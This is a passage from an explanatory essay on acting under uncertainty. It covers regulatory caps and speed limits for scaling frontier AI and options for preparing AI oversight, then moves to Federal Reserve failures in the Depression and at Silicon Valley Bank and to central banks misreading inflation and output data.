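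If the company stops voluntarily, it must think the chance is at least 50%, so society would want it to stop too. The regulator therefore has no reason to interfere with the company's decisions below the cap. The danger is that when the chance is between 20% and 50%, the company continues although society, with the same information, would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism". A tax on each step does not reliably prevent it. In the worst case, the company sees no bad news, stays just confident enough to pay the tax, and keeps going while society's potential losses grow without limit, whereas a hard cap would limit them.

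A fixed cap would eventually hold back good technology too, so the regulator should adjust the cap as it learns, but only when its own beliefs change. A company's confidence is a poor reason to raise the cap, because the company would be confident even at levels of risk that society would reject.

### Speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add time to this problem. A company can learn by scaling up its technology, or it can hold the scale constant while researchers study what already exists. Scaling up risks a permanent commitment to a dangerous technology, while waiting delays the benefits. They propose an adaptive speed limit, a ceiling on scale for each period that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Below the ceiling, the company can do what it likes and pays nothing.

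They prove that this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company might learn and however little of the harm it bears. The proof is long, but the main idea is fairly simple:

1. The company may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case the regulator can do no better than choose the path of scaling itself, so no rule can guarantee more than this.
2. The regulator sets the ceiling along the path it would have chosen. If the company follows the ceiling, the regulator gets the result it planned for.
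3. If the company stays below the ceiling, it has either seen bad news or wants to be able to stop in case bad news arrives. Society, which bears more of the harm, gains at least as much from this restraint, in proportion to what is at stake for it.

Among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later, provided the technology has a finite number of levels. The others in effect reward the company for scaling up toward the ceiling, and the regulator would later do better to cancel the reward. This matters because a company that expects the rule to change may act to influence the change.

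The model's assumptions suit frontier AI in some ways. Nobody can unlearn how to build a more capable system, and developers would not bear most of the harm from a disaster. Its assumption that there is only one company is much less realistic. A developer in a race may keep scaling after bad news because it expects its rivals to do so, and a ceiling in one country does not slow a developer in another. A regulator also needs a measure of scale that companies cannot easily manipulate.

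Most importantly, the regulator sets the ceiling based on its own beliefs. If it knows very little, even the best guarantee it can get might not be worth much. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should decide. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments now looks premature, because later models did no significant harm and people learned a great deal from them. That is a fair judgement of what happened, but a pause could still have been a sensible precaution given what people knew at the time.

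Slower scaling also gives people time to make the technology safer, for example through safety research or new laws. This benefit does not depend on the regulator learning anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it out of their main model, but they show that their results still hold if a dangerous technology can become safe over time.

### Building the power to regulate later

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy called "radical optionality" for regulators who don't know what is coming. They assume that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution may arrive within ten years and that nobody knows what it will be like. They also assume that governments will eventually have to oversee it because of its military uses, and that building an agency that can do this well takes years. They conclude that governments should start now with measures that hardly slow anyone down: requiring reports and audits,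 protecting whistleblowers, testing models, helping companies guard their model weights against theft, and hiring experts.

In option terms, the government is paying to make waiting more informative. In the publication example, every ten-percentage-point increase in the chance that tests will expose a dangerous model adds 3 to the value of waiting. Some of the measures also cost very little. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the US government proposed and later abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount of public money on such preparation, and argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless could be worth it. This is reasonable for money, but less so for skilled staff, who are scarce and cannot work on everything at once.

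The plan keeps the government's choices open, but it doesn't stop companies from building and releasing models while officials prepare, and some of those releases will be impossible to undo. Guarding model weights against theft helps with part of this problem, but not with weights that a company publishes on purpose.

In the licensing example, the value of waiting depends on how likely the legislature is to act later and how effective the law would be by then. Acting now was worth 10, and waiting was worth 20 if the legislature was certain to pass the law when needed and the later law was fully effective. If there is only a 70% chance that the legislature will act, and a later law will bring only 70% of its original benefit, waiting is worth 9.8 (20 × 0.7 × 0.7), so the legislature would do slightly better to pass the law now.

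It is doubtful that governments learn fast enough. Winter and Bullock say that the US and the EU are struggling to hire AI experts, and that Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much money as the US gives its counterpart. Details in a law can also go out of date quickly. A California bill from the summer of 2024, which the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model. The final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such thresholds, which is much faster than passing a new law.

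Good information also does not guarantee a good decision. Winter and Bullock themselves describe how experts underestimated COVID-19 in early 2020, and how the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power's growth would level off, even as it continued at about 25% a year. If AI advances in a similar way, officials may have the right data and still act too late.

They may also lack the power to act. The measures on Winter and Bullock's list mostly help a government find out that a model is dangerous, and it might still need a new law to stop the model. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off the list because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They acknowledge that even modest new capacity might tempt officials to regulate too much, and they rely on elected politicians to prevent this. Bullock adds that if the public suddenly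 demanded regulation, companies might prefer a government that could regulate competently.

One partial remedy is what Winter and Bullock call an if-then commitment, a rule that takes effect only when a specified event occurs. A legislature could decide in advance that if tests show a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must meet a stricter security standard before releasing it. Lawmakers would then not need to find the will to act during a crisis. The regulator would still have to run the tests and admit that a model had that ability.

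Speed limits deal with a hesitant regulator by changing what happens when it does nothing. Radical optionality lets companies go ahead until the government intervenes, so a deadlocked government would let a danger grow. Under a speed limit, companies may not pass the ceiling until the regulator raises it, so deadlock could hold back a useful technology for years, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call "a different kind of tragedy". A legislature that expects its regulator to be slow should therefore choose the default whose mistakes will be easier to undo.

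## How did central banks make banking crises worse?

Bank regulators have sometimes held back for too long or acted on a wrong diagnosis. In the early 1930s the US Federal Reserve let thousands of banks close, and some of its decisions caused more of them to fail. In 2022 its supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank, but were still gathering evidence when the bank collapsed in March 2023.

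### Why bank failures spread

A bank lends or invests most of its deposits, so in a panic even a sound bank may run out of cash and have to close. Economists call such a bank illiquid. An insolvent bank is worse off, because its assets are worth less than it owes.

Depositors usually can't tell solvent banks from insolvent ones, so one closure makes them nervous about other banks. A failing bank also sells its assets in a hurry, which lowers the value of similar assets elsewhere. A central bank can interrupt this by lending cash to banks that are illiquid but solvent. The principle of lending freely in a panic is called Bagehot's rule, after the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot.

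*On Milton Friedman's Ninetieth Birthday* (Bernanke, 2002) describes how American banks coped with runs before the Fed existed. When a run began, the banks of a city might jointly stop paying out cash for a few weeks, while the strongest worked out which of the others were sound and lent to them. Congress created the Fed in 1913 largely to handle panics better. After that, the big banks no longer thought it was their job to protect small ones, and the Fed didn't protect them either. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963) that the old arrangements would have prevented failures on the scale of the 1930s. If they were right, an overseer that fails to act can leave people less safe than having no overseer.

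### What the Fed did from 1928 to 1933

In early 1928 the US economy had just come out of a recession, commodity prices were falling and there was no sign of inflation. The Fed tightened policy anyway, mainly to stop speculation in shares. By July its New York branch was charging banks 5% for loans, the highest rate since 1921. The Fed also cut its holdings of government bonds from more than $600 million to $210 million, which left banks with less money to lend.

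The Federal Reserve Board in Washington wanted to talk banks out of lending to stockbrokers, while the New York Fed thought only higher interest rates would work. New York won the argument in 1929, and rates rose again. The Fed had a better reason to tighten by then than a year earlier, since output had been growing strongly. But higher rates affect farmers and factories as well as speculators. The economy peaked in August 1929, and production fell at an annual rate of 20% in the two months before the October crash.

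Bank panics began in late 1930, and most of the Fed did little to stop them. Many officials believed that weak banks had to fail before the banking system could recover. Most of the failing banks were also small and outside the Federal Reserve System, so officials did not feel responsible for them. But these banks kept deposits with larger banks in the cities. Mitchener and Richardson (2013) describe how regional panics drained those deposits from the big banks at the centre of the banking system.

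Under the gold standard, the Fed had to exchange dollars for gold at a fixed price. When Britain abandoned gold in September 1931, investors thought the United States might be next and hurried to convert their dollars. American depositors were withdrawing cash at the same time. Established practice called for a response to both problems, but the Fed responded only to the loss of gold. It raised the New York rate from 1.5% to 2.5% on October 9 and to 3.5% a week later, the sharpest increase in its history over so short a period. Gold stopped leaving the country, but 522 banks closed that month.

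In April 1932, under pressure from Congress, the Fed began buying large amounts of government bonds. The quantity of money fell more slowly, wholesale prices started to rise in July, and production followed in August. But most Fed officials thought the purchases were unnecessary because interest rates were already low. They overlooked falling prices, which made loans more costly to repay. If a business borrows $100 at 3% and prices fall by 10% over the year, the $103 it repays will buy as much as $114 did when it took out the loan. The Fed essentially stopped the purchases when Congress adjourned on July 16, and by the end of the year the economy had relapsed.

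Franklin Roosevelt won the election in November 1932 but did not take office until March, and he refused to say what he would do about the dollar. Investors guessed correctly that he might devalue it, and they again converted their dollars into gold. More banks failed, and the economy had its steepest decline of the period. Roosevelt then temporarily closed every bank in the country and cut the dollar's link with gold, and a recovery began.

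Most money is bank deposits, so a wave of bank failures destroys money. Friedman and Schwartz calculated that the US money supply fell by more than a third between August 1929 and March 1933. Over the decade, close to half of American commercial banks failed or merged.

### How much of this was the Fed's fault?

Money, prices and output fell together, but that does not show which of them caused the others. Friedman and Schwartz therefore looked for times when policy had changed for reasons other than the state of the economy, such as worry about share prices or the defence of gold. Each time policy tightened, the economy got worse. The bond purchases of 1932 are especially useful evidence because policy loosened and the economy improved, although Congress had demanded the purchases because the economy was so weak.

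Many economists put more of the blame on the gold standard, and comparisons between countries support them. Spain did not return to gold in the 1920s and had a mild depression. Britain left gold in September 1931, and its economy hit bottom a year later. France stayed on gold, and its economy did not hit bottom until April 1935. Bernanke sees this as further evidence for Friedman and Schwartz, because the gold standard spread the American shortage of money to other countries.

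The gold standard also partly excuses the Fed, which could not create money freely without risking its gold. But it does not excuse the Fed's conduct during the first panic, in late 1930, when the Fed had plenty of gold and more was arriving (Richardson and Troost, 2009, *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression*).

Others blame mistaken doctrine or poor leadership. Benjamin Strong, the head of the New York Fed and the country's most influential central banker, died in October 1928. Friedman and Schwartz thought he would have avoided many of the later mistakes. Bernanke thinks nobody can know that, but agrees that Strong's death left the Fed without a leader and short of expertise. These explanations are largely compatible with Friedman and Schwartz's account, since they are about why the Fed made its mistakes.

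A more serious challenge is that the banks may have been insolvent. If they failed because the economy had shrunk and borrowers could not repay, emergency loans would have achieved little. Canada also had no significant bank failures, yet its output fell as much as that of the United States. But Bernanke's research on 26 countries found that panics did make the depression worse, even among countries with the same policy on gold.

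At Friedman's birthday celebration, Bernanke, then a Fed governor, said that perhaps none of Friedman and Schwartz's examples was convincing alone, but he ended his speech by telling them, "You're right, we did it. We're very sorry." The lesson affected policy after the 2008 crisis, when the Fed added so much money to bank reserves that quite a few observers predicted runaway inflation. Money and Banking's *Monetary Policy* (2014) explains that this did not happen because damaged banks did not turn the reserves into new lending and deposits.

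### One state with two policies

Richardson and Troost found a way to test whether emergency lending could have saved banks. The Fed's twelve regional banks had a lot of independence in the 1930s, and Mississippi was split between two of them. The Atlanta Fed was responsible for the southern half of the state and the St. Louis Fed for the northern half.

The Atlanta Fed followed Bagehot's rule and had rushed cash to banks in four earlier panics. The St. Louis Fed believed that credit should shrink in a recession because a smaller economy needed less of it. When it did lend, it required $2 of a bank's best assets as collateral for every $1 it lent, twice the usual amount. These policies had little to do with Mississippi, which was a small part of both districts.

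In November 1930 Caldwell and Company, a large financial group in Tennessee, collapsed and brought down banks in several states. Over the next three weeks, the Atlanta Fed's total credit to its member banks rose by more than $8.1 million, while the St. Louis Fed's fell by more than $11.8 million. The panic reached Mississippi on December 19. Forty-nine banks there soon closed, and deposits fell by nearly 30% at a time of year when farmers normally deposited their harvest money.

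The table shows the percentage of Mississippi banks that closed, at least temporarily, in each year from July to June.

| | Atlanta's part | St. Louis's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1929–30, before the panic | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| 1930–31, the panic | 14.2% | 39.5% |
| 1931–32, after St. Louis changed its policy | 14.9% | 11.8% |
| 1932–33 | 7.5% | 7.9% |

In the panic year, banks in the St. Louis Fed's part of the state were almost three times as likely to close as banks in the rest of the state. The St. Louis Fed dropped its opposition to lending in July 1931, and the large gap disappeared.

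Richardson and Troost then allowed for differences in the banks' size, cash, capital and local economy. In their basic model, the panic added about 36 percentage points to an average bank's cumulative risk of getting into serious trouble, and Atlanta's policy removed about 30 of them. The result was similar when they looked only at banks near the border.

Their evidence also suggests that many of the banks that closed were solvent. Examiners had judged the assets good at 37 of the 67 banks that closed in St. Louis's part during the panic, compared with 3 of 12 in Atlanta's part. The damage reached other businesses too. Between 1929 and 1933, the number of wholesale firms fell by 35% in the north and 18% in the south. Atlanta made a profit on its emergency loans because the banks repaid them.

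Something else could have caused the difference, because this was not a true experiment. But that other cause would have had to harm banks right up to the district border without crossing it, and only for about ten weeks. The state's rules were the same on both sides, and its bank examiners rotated between north and south. Richardson and Troost searched newspapers and official records for another cause and found none.

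How much lending would have achieved elsewhere is less certain. Mississippi was a farming state with many small banks, although most banks that failed nationwide were also small and rural. Some of the banks that the Atlanta Fed helped may have only failed later. From 1929 to 1933, 27% of the banks in its part of Mississippi closed permanently, compared with 34% in the St. Louis Fed's part, a much smaller gap than in the panic year. Richardson and Troost also leave open whether stopping the first panic would have prevented the later ones.

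*Monetary Intervention Really Did Mitigate Banking Panics During the Great Depression* (Jalil, 2012) compared counties along the border of the Atlanta Fed's district and also found that Atlanta's policies reduced bank closures, by 32% to 48%. *Arresting Banking Panics* covers a 1929 panic in Florida that began after fruit flies ruined the citrus harvest and Congress failed to compensate the farmers. The Atlanta Fed stopped the panic from spreading by rushing in cash.

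### Why half a rescue can achieve much less than half as much

Suppose 10 banks fail, and each failure brings down another 1.2 banks on average. Each round of failures is larger than the last, and the panic continues until few vulnerable banks are left. If the central bank lends freely, each failure brings down only 0.4 others on average, so the rounds shrink quickly (10, 4, 1.6 and so on) and about 17 banks fail in total.

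Now suppose the central bank lends half as much, and this has half the effect. Each failure then causes 0.8 further failures on average, so each round is 80% the size of the last, and 50 banks fail in total. That is 40 failures beyond the original 10, compared with about 7 when the central bank lends the full amount.

Uncertainty makes the smaller response look even worse. Suppose 10 banks fail at first, and full lending might reduce the number of further failures that each failure causes to either 0.2 or 0.6, with equal chances. The total is then 12.5 or 25 banks, or about 19 on average. With half as much lending, each failure causes 0.7 or 0.9 more, and the total is 33 or 100 banks, or about 67 on average. The larger response narrows the range of possible outcomes here, whereas in Brainard's model it widens the range.

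This example leaves out the cost of lending and assumes that lending works. If the banks are insolvent, lending more may only increase the losses. The case for lending aggressively also depends on how easily failures spread. If, without help, each failure would bring down only 0.2 more banks, 12.5 banks would fail in total, and the central bank could save at most 2.5 of them.

A mistaken policy can do much more damage when the banking system is already fragile. If ten banks fail at first, and an increase in interest rates raises the average number of further failures that each failure causes from 0.2 to 0.3, the total rises only from 12.5 to about 14. If the increase raises that average from 0.8 to 0.9, the total doubles from 50 to 100. By October 1931 the American banking system was probably much closer to the second case.

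### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value, and customers began to withdraw their deposits. Government insurance did not cover most of the deposits, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they became worried.

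On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed to raise capital. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review, customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the day after. Together, these amounts were about 85% of its deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days in 2008. California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on March 10. Signature Bank, another large lender, failed in the panic two days later, as Good Morning America (2023) reported.

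The Fed's supervisors had noticed many of the problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved safety warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. A speech reported in EconoTimes' *BIS publishes speech on failures in Silicon Valley Bank oversight* (2026) gives a total of 54 warnings before the failure, presumably including those the bank had resolved. But supervisors never ordered it to change its bond holdings. The review describes a series of delays:

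- **2020 to 2022.** Each year's examination found weaknesses in how the bank managed the risk of rising interest rates. Supervisors did not issue a formal warning about this until November 2022.
- **November 2021.** Supervisors issued six warnings about the bank's ability to meet withdrawals. They kept its rating at satisfactory, partly because they had given it that rating only four months earlier.
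- **August 2022.** They downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017.
- **2022 to 2023.** They spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems. It failed before they delivered the agreement.
- **February 2023.** Staff briefed the Fed's Board on banks at risk from rising rates and named this bank as an example.

The review concluded that supervisors were too focused on collecting more evidence and reaching consensus. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In 2021, staff dropped a planned agreement about the bank's computer systems because they didn't think policymakers would pursue it.

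The Fed had also weakened its rules in 2018 by doubling the asset threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision for Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* quotes Michael Barr, who led the review, as writing that the Fed's rules had not accounted for the contagion that followed.

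The Fed was investigating itself, and it now says this review was quick and limited in scope. Its current vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, hired a consulting firm, Starling, to conduct another. The first findings, from September 2026, blamed a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisors rather than deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. However, Campbell (2026) notes in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that these findings came from assessing three earlier government reviews.

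Starling's second report, published on November 30, drew on interviews with current and former officials. According to CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026), the report found that supervisors knew about major weaknesses months in advance and did a lot of work without fixing the main one, the risk from rising interest rates. It also found that such problems kept recurring at the Fed and were not limited to particular officials or policies.

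The new review has critics too. In a June letter, members of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) questioned Starling's apparent ties to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 deregulation of large banks, and pointed out that Bowman had voted for it. Both reviews conclude that supervisors knew enough to act sooner, but they give different reasons for the delay. Both causes could have contributed, since weaker rules and pressure for more proof can make officials more hesitant.

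News of a harsh order could itself start a run, which gives supervisors one good reason to be careful. But they normally keep their ratings and warnings confidential, and waiting made Silicon Valley Bank's problem more dangerous to fix. The bank could have sold its long-term bonds at little or no loss before interest rates rose. By March 2023 it had to sell at a large loss, and announcing that loss helped set off the run.

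### Doubt, doctrine and the wrong direction

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors delayed while they gathered more proof. Waiting for evidence has option value only if the evidence could change the decision, and it is hard to think of anything they were likely to learn after late 2022 that would have persuaded them to leave the bank alone. They could have set a deadline in advance for acting on what they knew. They also needed to look further ahead, because the bank's past results were a poor guide to how higher interest rates would affect it. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance requiring supervisors to assess future risks as well as financial indicators.

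The St. Louis Fed held back for a different reason. It was confident that lending in a slump would do harm, so advice about how to act under uncertainty would have made no difference to it. Inaction based on confidence can look like prudence from the outside, but one way to tell the two apart is to ask officials what evidence would make them act. It also helped that several regional banks had different policies, because economists could compare the results, although they did not publish this comparison until decades later.

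The Fed acted forcefully in 1928 to curb speculation and in October 1931 to protect its gold. A more forceful response of the same kind would probably have done even more harm to the banks. The 1931 rate increase achieved its purpose, but the Fed was wrong to treat the loss of gold as the only problem. Bagehot advised a country losing gold during a panic to raise interest rates and, at the same time, lend freely to sound banks at the higher rate.

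## What went wrong when central banks misread the economy?

A central bank can have the right aims and still misjudge the state of the economy. Early figures for output and inflation are often wrong, and nobody can directly observe how much more the economy could produce. Such misjudgments led to the inflation of the 1970s and to several smaller mistakes.

### Responding to a noisy signal

Suppose a regulator measures a danger and gets a reading 10 above average. The measurement contains random errors, which vary as much as the danger itself does. The reading could come from a real increase, an error or some of each. On average half of it is real, so the best estimate is 5. In general, if both the danger and the errors follow a bell curve:

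best estimate = average + (reading − average) × variance of the danger / (variance of the danger + variance of the errors)

The estimate would be 7.5 if the errors had a third of the danger's variance, and 2.5 if they had three times its variance.

The regulator should then respond to the best estimate as if it were certain. If each unit of policy removes 2 units of danger, a reading of 10 with a best estimate of 5 calls for 2.5 units of policy instead of 5. Suppose the danger and the errors each have a variance of 100. Doing nothing has an average loss of 100. So does responding to the full reading, which removes the danger but adds the error. Responding to the best estimate cuts the loss to 50.

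Brainard gives a separate reason for a smaller response, which is doubt about the policy's effect. Both reasons can apply at once. If each unit of policy removes 2 units of danger, give or take 1, the best response falls again, from 2.5 units of policy to 2.

The best-estimate rule also applies to reassuring readings. If the danger averages 20 and one reading is 10, the best estimate is 15, so the regulator should do more than it would if it relied on the reading alone.

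In *Monetary Policy Evaluation With Noisy Information*, Orphanides (1998) used a small model of the US economy to test the effect of ignoring noise in the data. Rules designed for perfect data seemed likely to produce much better results than the Fed had achieved in the 1980s and early 1990s. With data as noisy as the Fed's had been, the same rules did worse than the Fed. The best rules for noisy data still responded to the data, but less strongly.

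The best-estimate rule requires the regulator to know the average and the size of the errors. Random errors tend to cancel out over many readings, but if the average has shifted, every estimate will be wrong in the same direction. Williams (2004), in *Robust Estimation and Monetary Policy with Unobserved Structural Change*, found that policies based on best estimates perform poorly when the central bank is unsure how benchmarks like this average move. In the 1970s, these benchmarks moved a long way before anyone noticed.

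### A sensible rule with the wrong data

In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a simple rule for setting interest rates, which closely matched what the Fed had done from 1987 to 1992:

interest rate = inflation + 2 + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap

The output gap here is a percentage, and it is negative when the economy has spare capacity. The rule has a 2% inflation target and is based on the assumption that an interest rate 2 points above inflation neither stimulates nor slows the economy.

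If inflation is 6% and the economy is at full capacity, the rule gives an interest rate of 10%, which is 4 points above inflation and slows the economy. If the central bank wrongly believes that output is 6% below capacity, the rule gives 7%, only 1 point above inflation, which stimulates the economy even though inflation is already too high. Inflation would stop rising only at 8%, where the rule's response to inflation offsets its response to spare capacity that doesn't exist.

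Taylor had argued that his rule for setting interest rates would have prevented the inflation of the 1970s, but he used data that had since been revised. *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2000) recalculated the rule's rate for each quarter from late 1968 to the end of 1979, using only figures that the government had published by that quarter. The results were close to the rates the Fed actually set. *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation* (Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell, 2009) points out that if the Fed was in effect following the rule, the rule is a doubtful guide for later policy.

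Compared with later estimates, the official figures overstated spare capacity by about 2 percentage points in 1969 and by more than 10 in 1975. This alone made the rule's interest rate between 1 and 5 points too low. There were several reasons for the error:

- **Growth.** Officials assumed in 1970 that the economy's capacity would grow by 4.3% a year, much as output had in the 1950s and 1960s. From 1970 to 1998, output grew by only 2.8% a year.
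- **Unemployment.** They thought unemployment could fall to 4% without pushing up inflation. Economists call this level the natural rate of unemployment, and later estimates put it at about 6%. By a rule of thumb of the time, that 2-point error was worth 6 points of output.
- **Output.** Early figures also understated what the economy was already producing, which may account for as much as 5 points of the error in 1975.

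These estimates were not controversial. Most researchers outside the government got similar results, and some were even more optimistic.

The estimates influenced decisions. In August 1970 inflation was over 4%, and the Fed's policy committee was evenly split on whether to cut interest rates further. One governor argued for a cut because forecasts showed that output would still be 5.5% to 6% below capacity the following spring, and the committee decided to cut. The forecasts of output were quite accurate, but the estimate of capacity was far too high.

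Officials learned, but slowly. In January 1977 the government cut its estimate of the economy's 1976 capacity by 4 points. Throughout 1976 the Fed had kept its rate about 2 points above the rule, as it would have if it had known the revision was coming.

Even modest errors can do a lot of damage if they last. *Monetary-Policy Rules and the Great Inflation* (Orphanides, 2002) uses a version of Taylor's rule that responds to unemployment instead of output. Under that rule, underestimating the natural rate of unemployment by 1 point or forecasting inflation 1 point too low has the same effect as aiming for inflation 3 points too high. The Fed's staff underestimated inflation by about 1 point on average in the 1970s.

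### Watching changes instead of levels

*Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates* (Orphanides and Williams, 2002) proposed a rule that does not use the natural rate. The central bank starts from its current interest rate, raises it if inflation is above target, and cuts it if unemployment has risen since the last quarter.

Suppose the natural rate of unemployment rises from 4% to 6% and unemployment rises with it, but the central bank still believes the natural rate is 4%. If the bank cuts the interest rate by 1.5 points for every point of apparent excess unemployment, it will keep the rate 3 points too low until it revises its estimate. Suppose instead that the bank responds to changes in unemployment, cutting the rate by 1 point for each point that unemployment rises, and that each quarter it raises the rate by half a point for each point of inflation above target. It will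 cut by 2 points while unemployment is rising and then stop. If inflation is 2 points above target, it will reverse the whole cut within two quarters.

Orphanides and Williams simulated a 1.5-point rise in the natural rates of unemployment and interest that the central bank noticed only gradually. Under a rule designed for perfect knowledge, inflation rose to nearly 7 points above target and was still nearly 3 points above it after seven years. Under their own rule, inflation still rose at first but returned to target much sooner.

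In their main model, the rule based on changes had a loss of 1.46, however badly the central bank misjudged the natural rates. The rule designed for perfect knowledge had a loss of 1.23 with no such errors, but 4.71 with fairly small errors and 32.58 with the largest ones they compared. Overestimating the errors therefore did much less harm than underestimating them, so they advise central banks to assume that their errors are larger than they seem.

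This result depends on people looking ahead when they form expectations. In a model where people mostly expect inflation to continue as before, the rule based on changes had a loss of 5.13, compared with 2.19 for the other rule under perfect knowledge. The rule based on changes did better only with the largest errors. A rule that ignores levels gives up useful information, which can make its results much worse.

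### Wrong numbers or wrong theory?

Romer and Romer (2012), in *The Most Dangerous Idea in Federal Reserve History*, agree that overconfidence started the inflation, because officials in the mid-1960s thought they could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation. But they argue that the inflation continued because officials later came to think interest rates could do little about it.

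In May 1971 a Fed economist told the policy committee that inflation had "something like a 4 per cent floor". Fed chairman Arthur Burns said the next month that much higher unemployment would not noticeably slow the growth of wages and costs, and called for government limits on wages and prices instead. The same pessimism returned in 1978 and 1979 under his successor, William Miller.

In Brainard's model, policymakers should respond more strongly when their policy tool is weaker, because it takes more of it to close the gap. These officials did the opposite because they thought higher interest rates would eliminate too many jobs for too little benefit. They also got little evidence about whether they were right, since they hadn't tried it. That evidence came after Paul Volcker took over the Fed in 1979. Higher interest rates, which averaged 16.4% in 1981, brought inflation down from 13.5%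 in 1980 to 3.2% in 1983, but they also pushed unemployment above 10%.

Nelson (2004), in *The Great Inflation of the Seventies*, makes a similar argument about the United States and Britain. In his account, officials blamed inflation on unions, oil producers and other causes of rising costs, so they tried to control it by limiting wages and prices. They used interest rates mainly to support output and jobs.

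Britain is useful for comparing the two explanations because bad data can't explain its low interest rates in the 1970s. A central bank has to raise its interest rate by more than 1 point for each extra point of inflation, or borrowing becomes cheaper after adjusting for inflation. With revised data, the Fed seems to have raised its rate by only about 0.7 points for each point of inflation in the 1970s. With the data available at the time, the figure is about 1.6, which supports Orphanides. But Britain's figure is only about 0.3 even with the data of the time. In 1975 British inflation was almost 25%, while short-term interest rates averaged about 10%.

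The two explanations together account for inflation in the United States better than either does alone. Officials should have taken high inflation as a sign that the economy had less spare capacity than they thought, but those who blamed unions and oil producers for it had no reason to. Nelson accepts that bad estimates caused a sizable part of the American inflation, but considers the mistaken theory more important. Burns later blamed the estimates, among other things. He may have been partly right, but it is easier for an official to admit to poor data than to misunderstanding inflation.

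### Reserve requirements in 1936 and 1937

In 1936 the US economy was recovering from the Depression, but unemployment was still very high. Banks held far more reserves than the law required, and the Fed feared that the banks would eventually lend out the excess and cause inflation. It doubled the required reserves as what it called "a measure of prevention", in three steps in August 1936, March 1937 and May 1937. For large banks in New York and Chicago, the requirement rose from 13% to 26% of checking deposits. A severe recession began in May 1937, and output fell by about 10%. The Fed partly reversed the increases in April 1938.

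Friedman and Schwartz blamed the Fed for the 1937-38 recession. They thought that banks wanted to keep a cushion above the legal minimum, and cut lending to rebuild it when the Fed raised reserve requirements. Calomiris, Mason and Wheelock (2022), in *Did Doubling Reserve Requirements Cause the 1937-38 Recession?*, checked this with records from individual banks. They found that most banks already wanted to hold more reserves than the new rules required, so the increases did not generally reduce lending. For example, a bank that chooses to hold $30 in reserves for every $100 of deposits can ignore an increase in the minimum from $13 to $26.

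The Fed did misread the economy. Its well-known increase in reserve requirements probably mattered little, but its fear of inflation may have done harm in other ways. Around the same time, the Treasury stopped gold from abroad from adding to the money supply. The National Interest's *The New Deal and Recovery* notes that Friedman and Schwartz considered this just as important as the reserve requirements. It also describes a theory that official worries about inflation changed what people expected, which could have hurt the economy even if banks lent as before.

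### Europe's increases of 2008 and 2011

On July 3, 2008, the European Central Bank (ECB) raised its main interest rate from 4% to 4.25%. Inflation in the euro area was about 4%, mostly because of expensive oil and food, and the ECB feared that wages would follow prices up, as they had in the 1970s. But the economy was already shrinking. Lehman Brothers failed in September, and the ECB cut the rate to 3.75% on October 8 and to 1% by May 2009.

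In 2011 oil prices rose again, and inflation approached 3%. The ECB raised its rate from 1% to 1.25% in April and to 1.5% in July, during a crisis over the debts of several member countries. It began cutting the rate in November, at Draghi's first meeting as president, and by December the rate was back to 1%. The euro area had meanwhile entered a recession that lasted until early 2013.

In both years the ECB treated a temporary jump in prices as a sign of lasting inflation. Its rate increases were small, and much larger shocks hit the economy at about the same time, so the increases probably caused only a small part of the damage. The 2008 increase looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time, since few people expected the financial crisis to become so severe.

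### The slow start of 2021

The Fed made the opposite mistake in 2021. In March its officials expected inflation of 2.4% for the year, by their preferred measure, but it turned out to be more than 5%. They thought shortages caused by the pandemic would soon pass. The Fed had also adopted a strategy in 2020 of tolerating inflation moderately above 2% for a time, after a decade when it had mostly been too low.

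The Fed kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022. By then consumer price inflation was about 8%, and it peaked at 9.1% in June. By July 2023 the Fed had raised its rate to a range of 5.25% to 5.5%, with increases of three quarters of a point at four meetings in a row. The ECB started raising its deposit rate in July 2022 and took it from −0.5% to 4% in 14 months.

Under the best-estimate rule, the Fed was partly right to stay calm about inflation at first. Suppose inflation averages 2%, and one month's figure, at an annual rate, is 6%. If noise and real changes in inflation vary equally, the best estimate is 4%. After nine such months with independent errors, it is 5.6%. A central bank should therefore discount surprising figures less as they accumulate. In practice, evidence builds up more slowly than in this example because temporary shocks can last for several months. Even so,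 there was a strong case for raising rates by late 2021.

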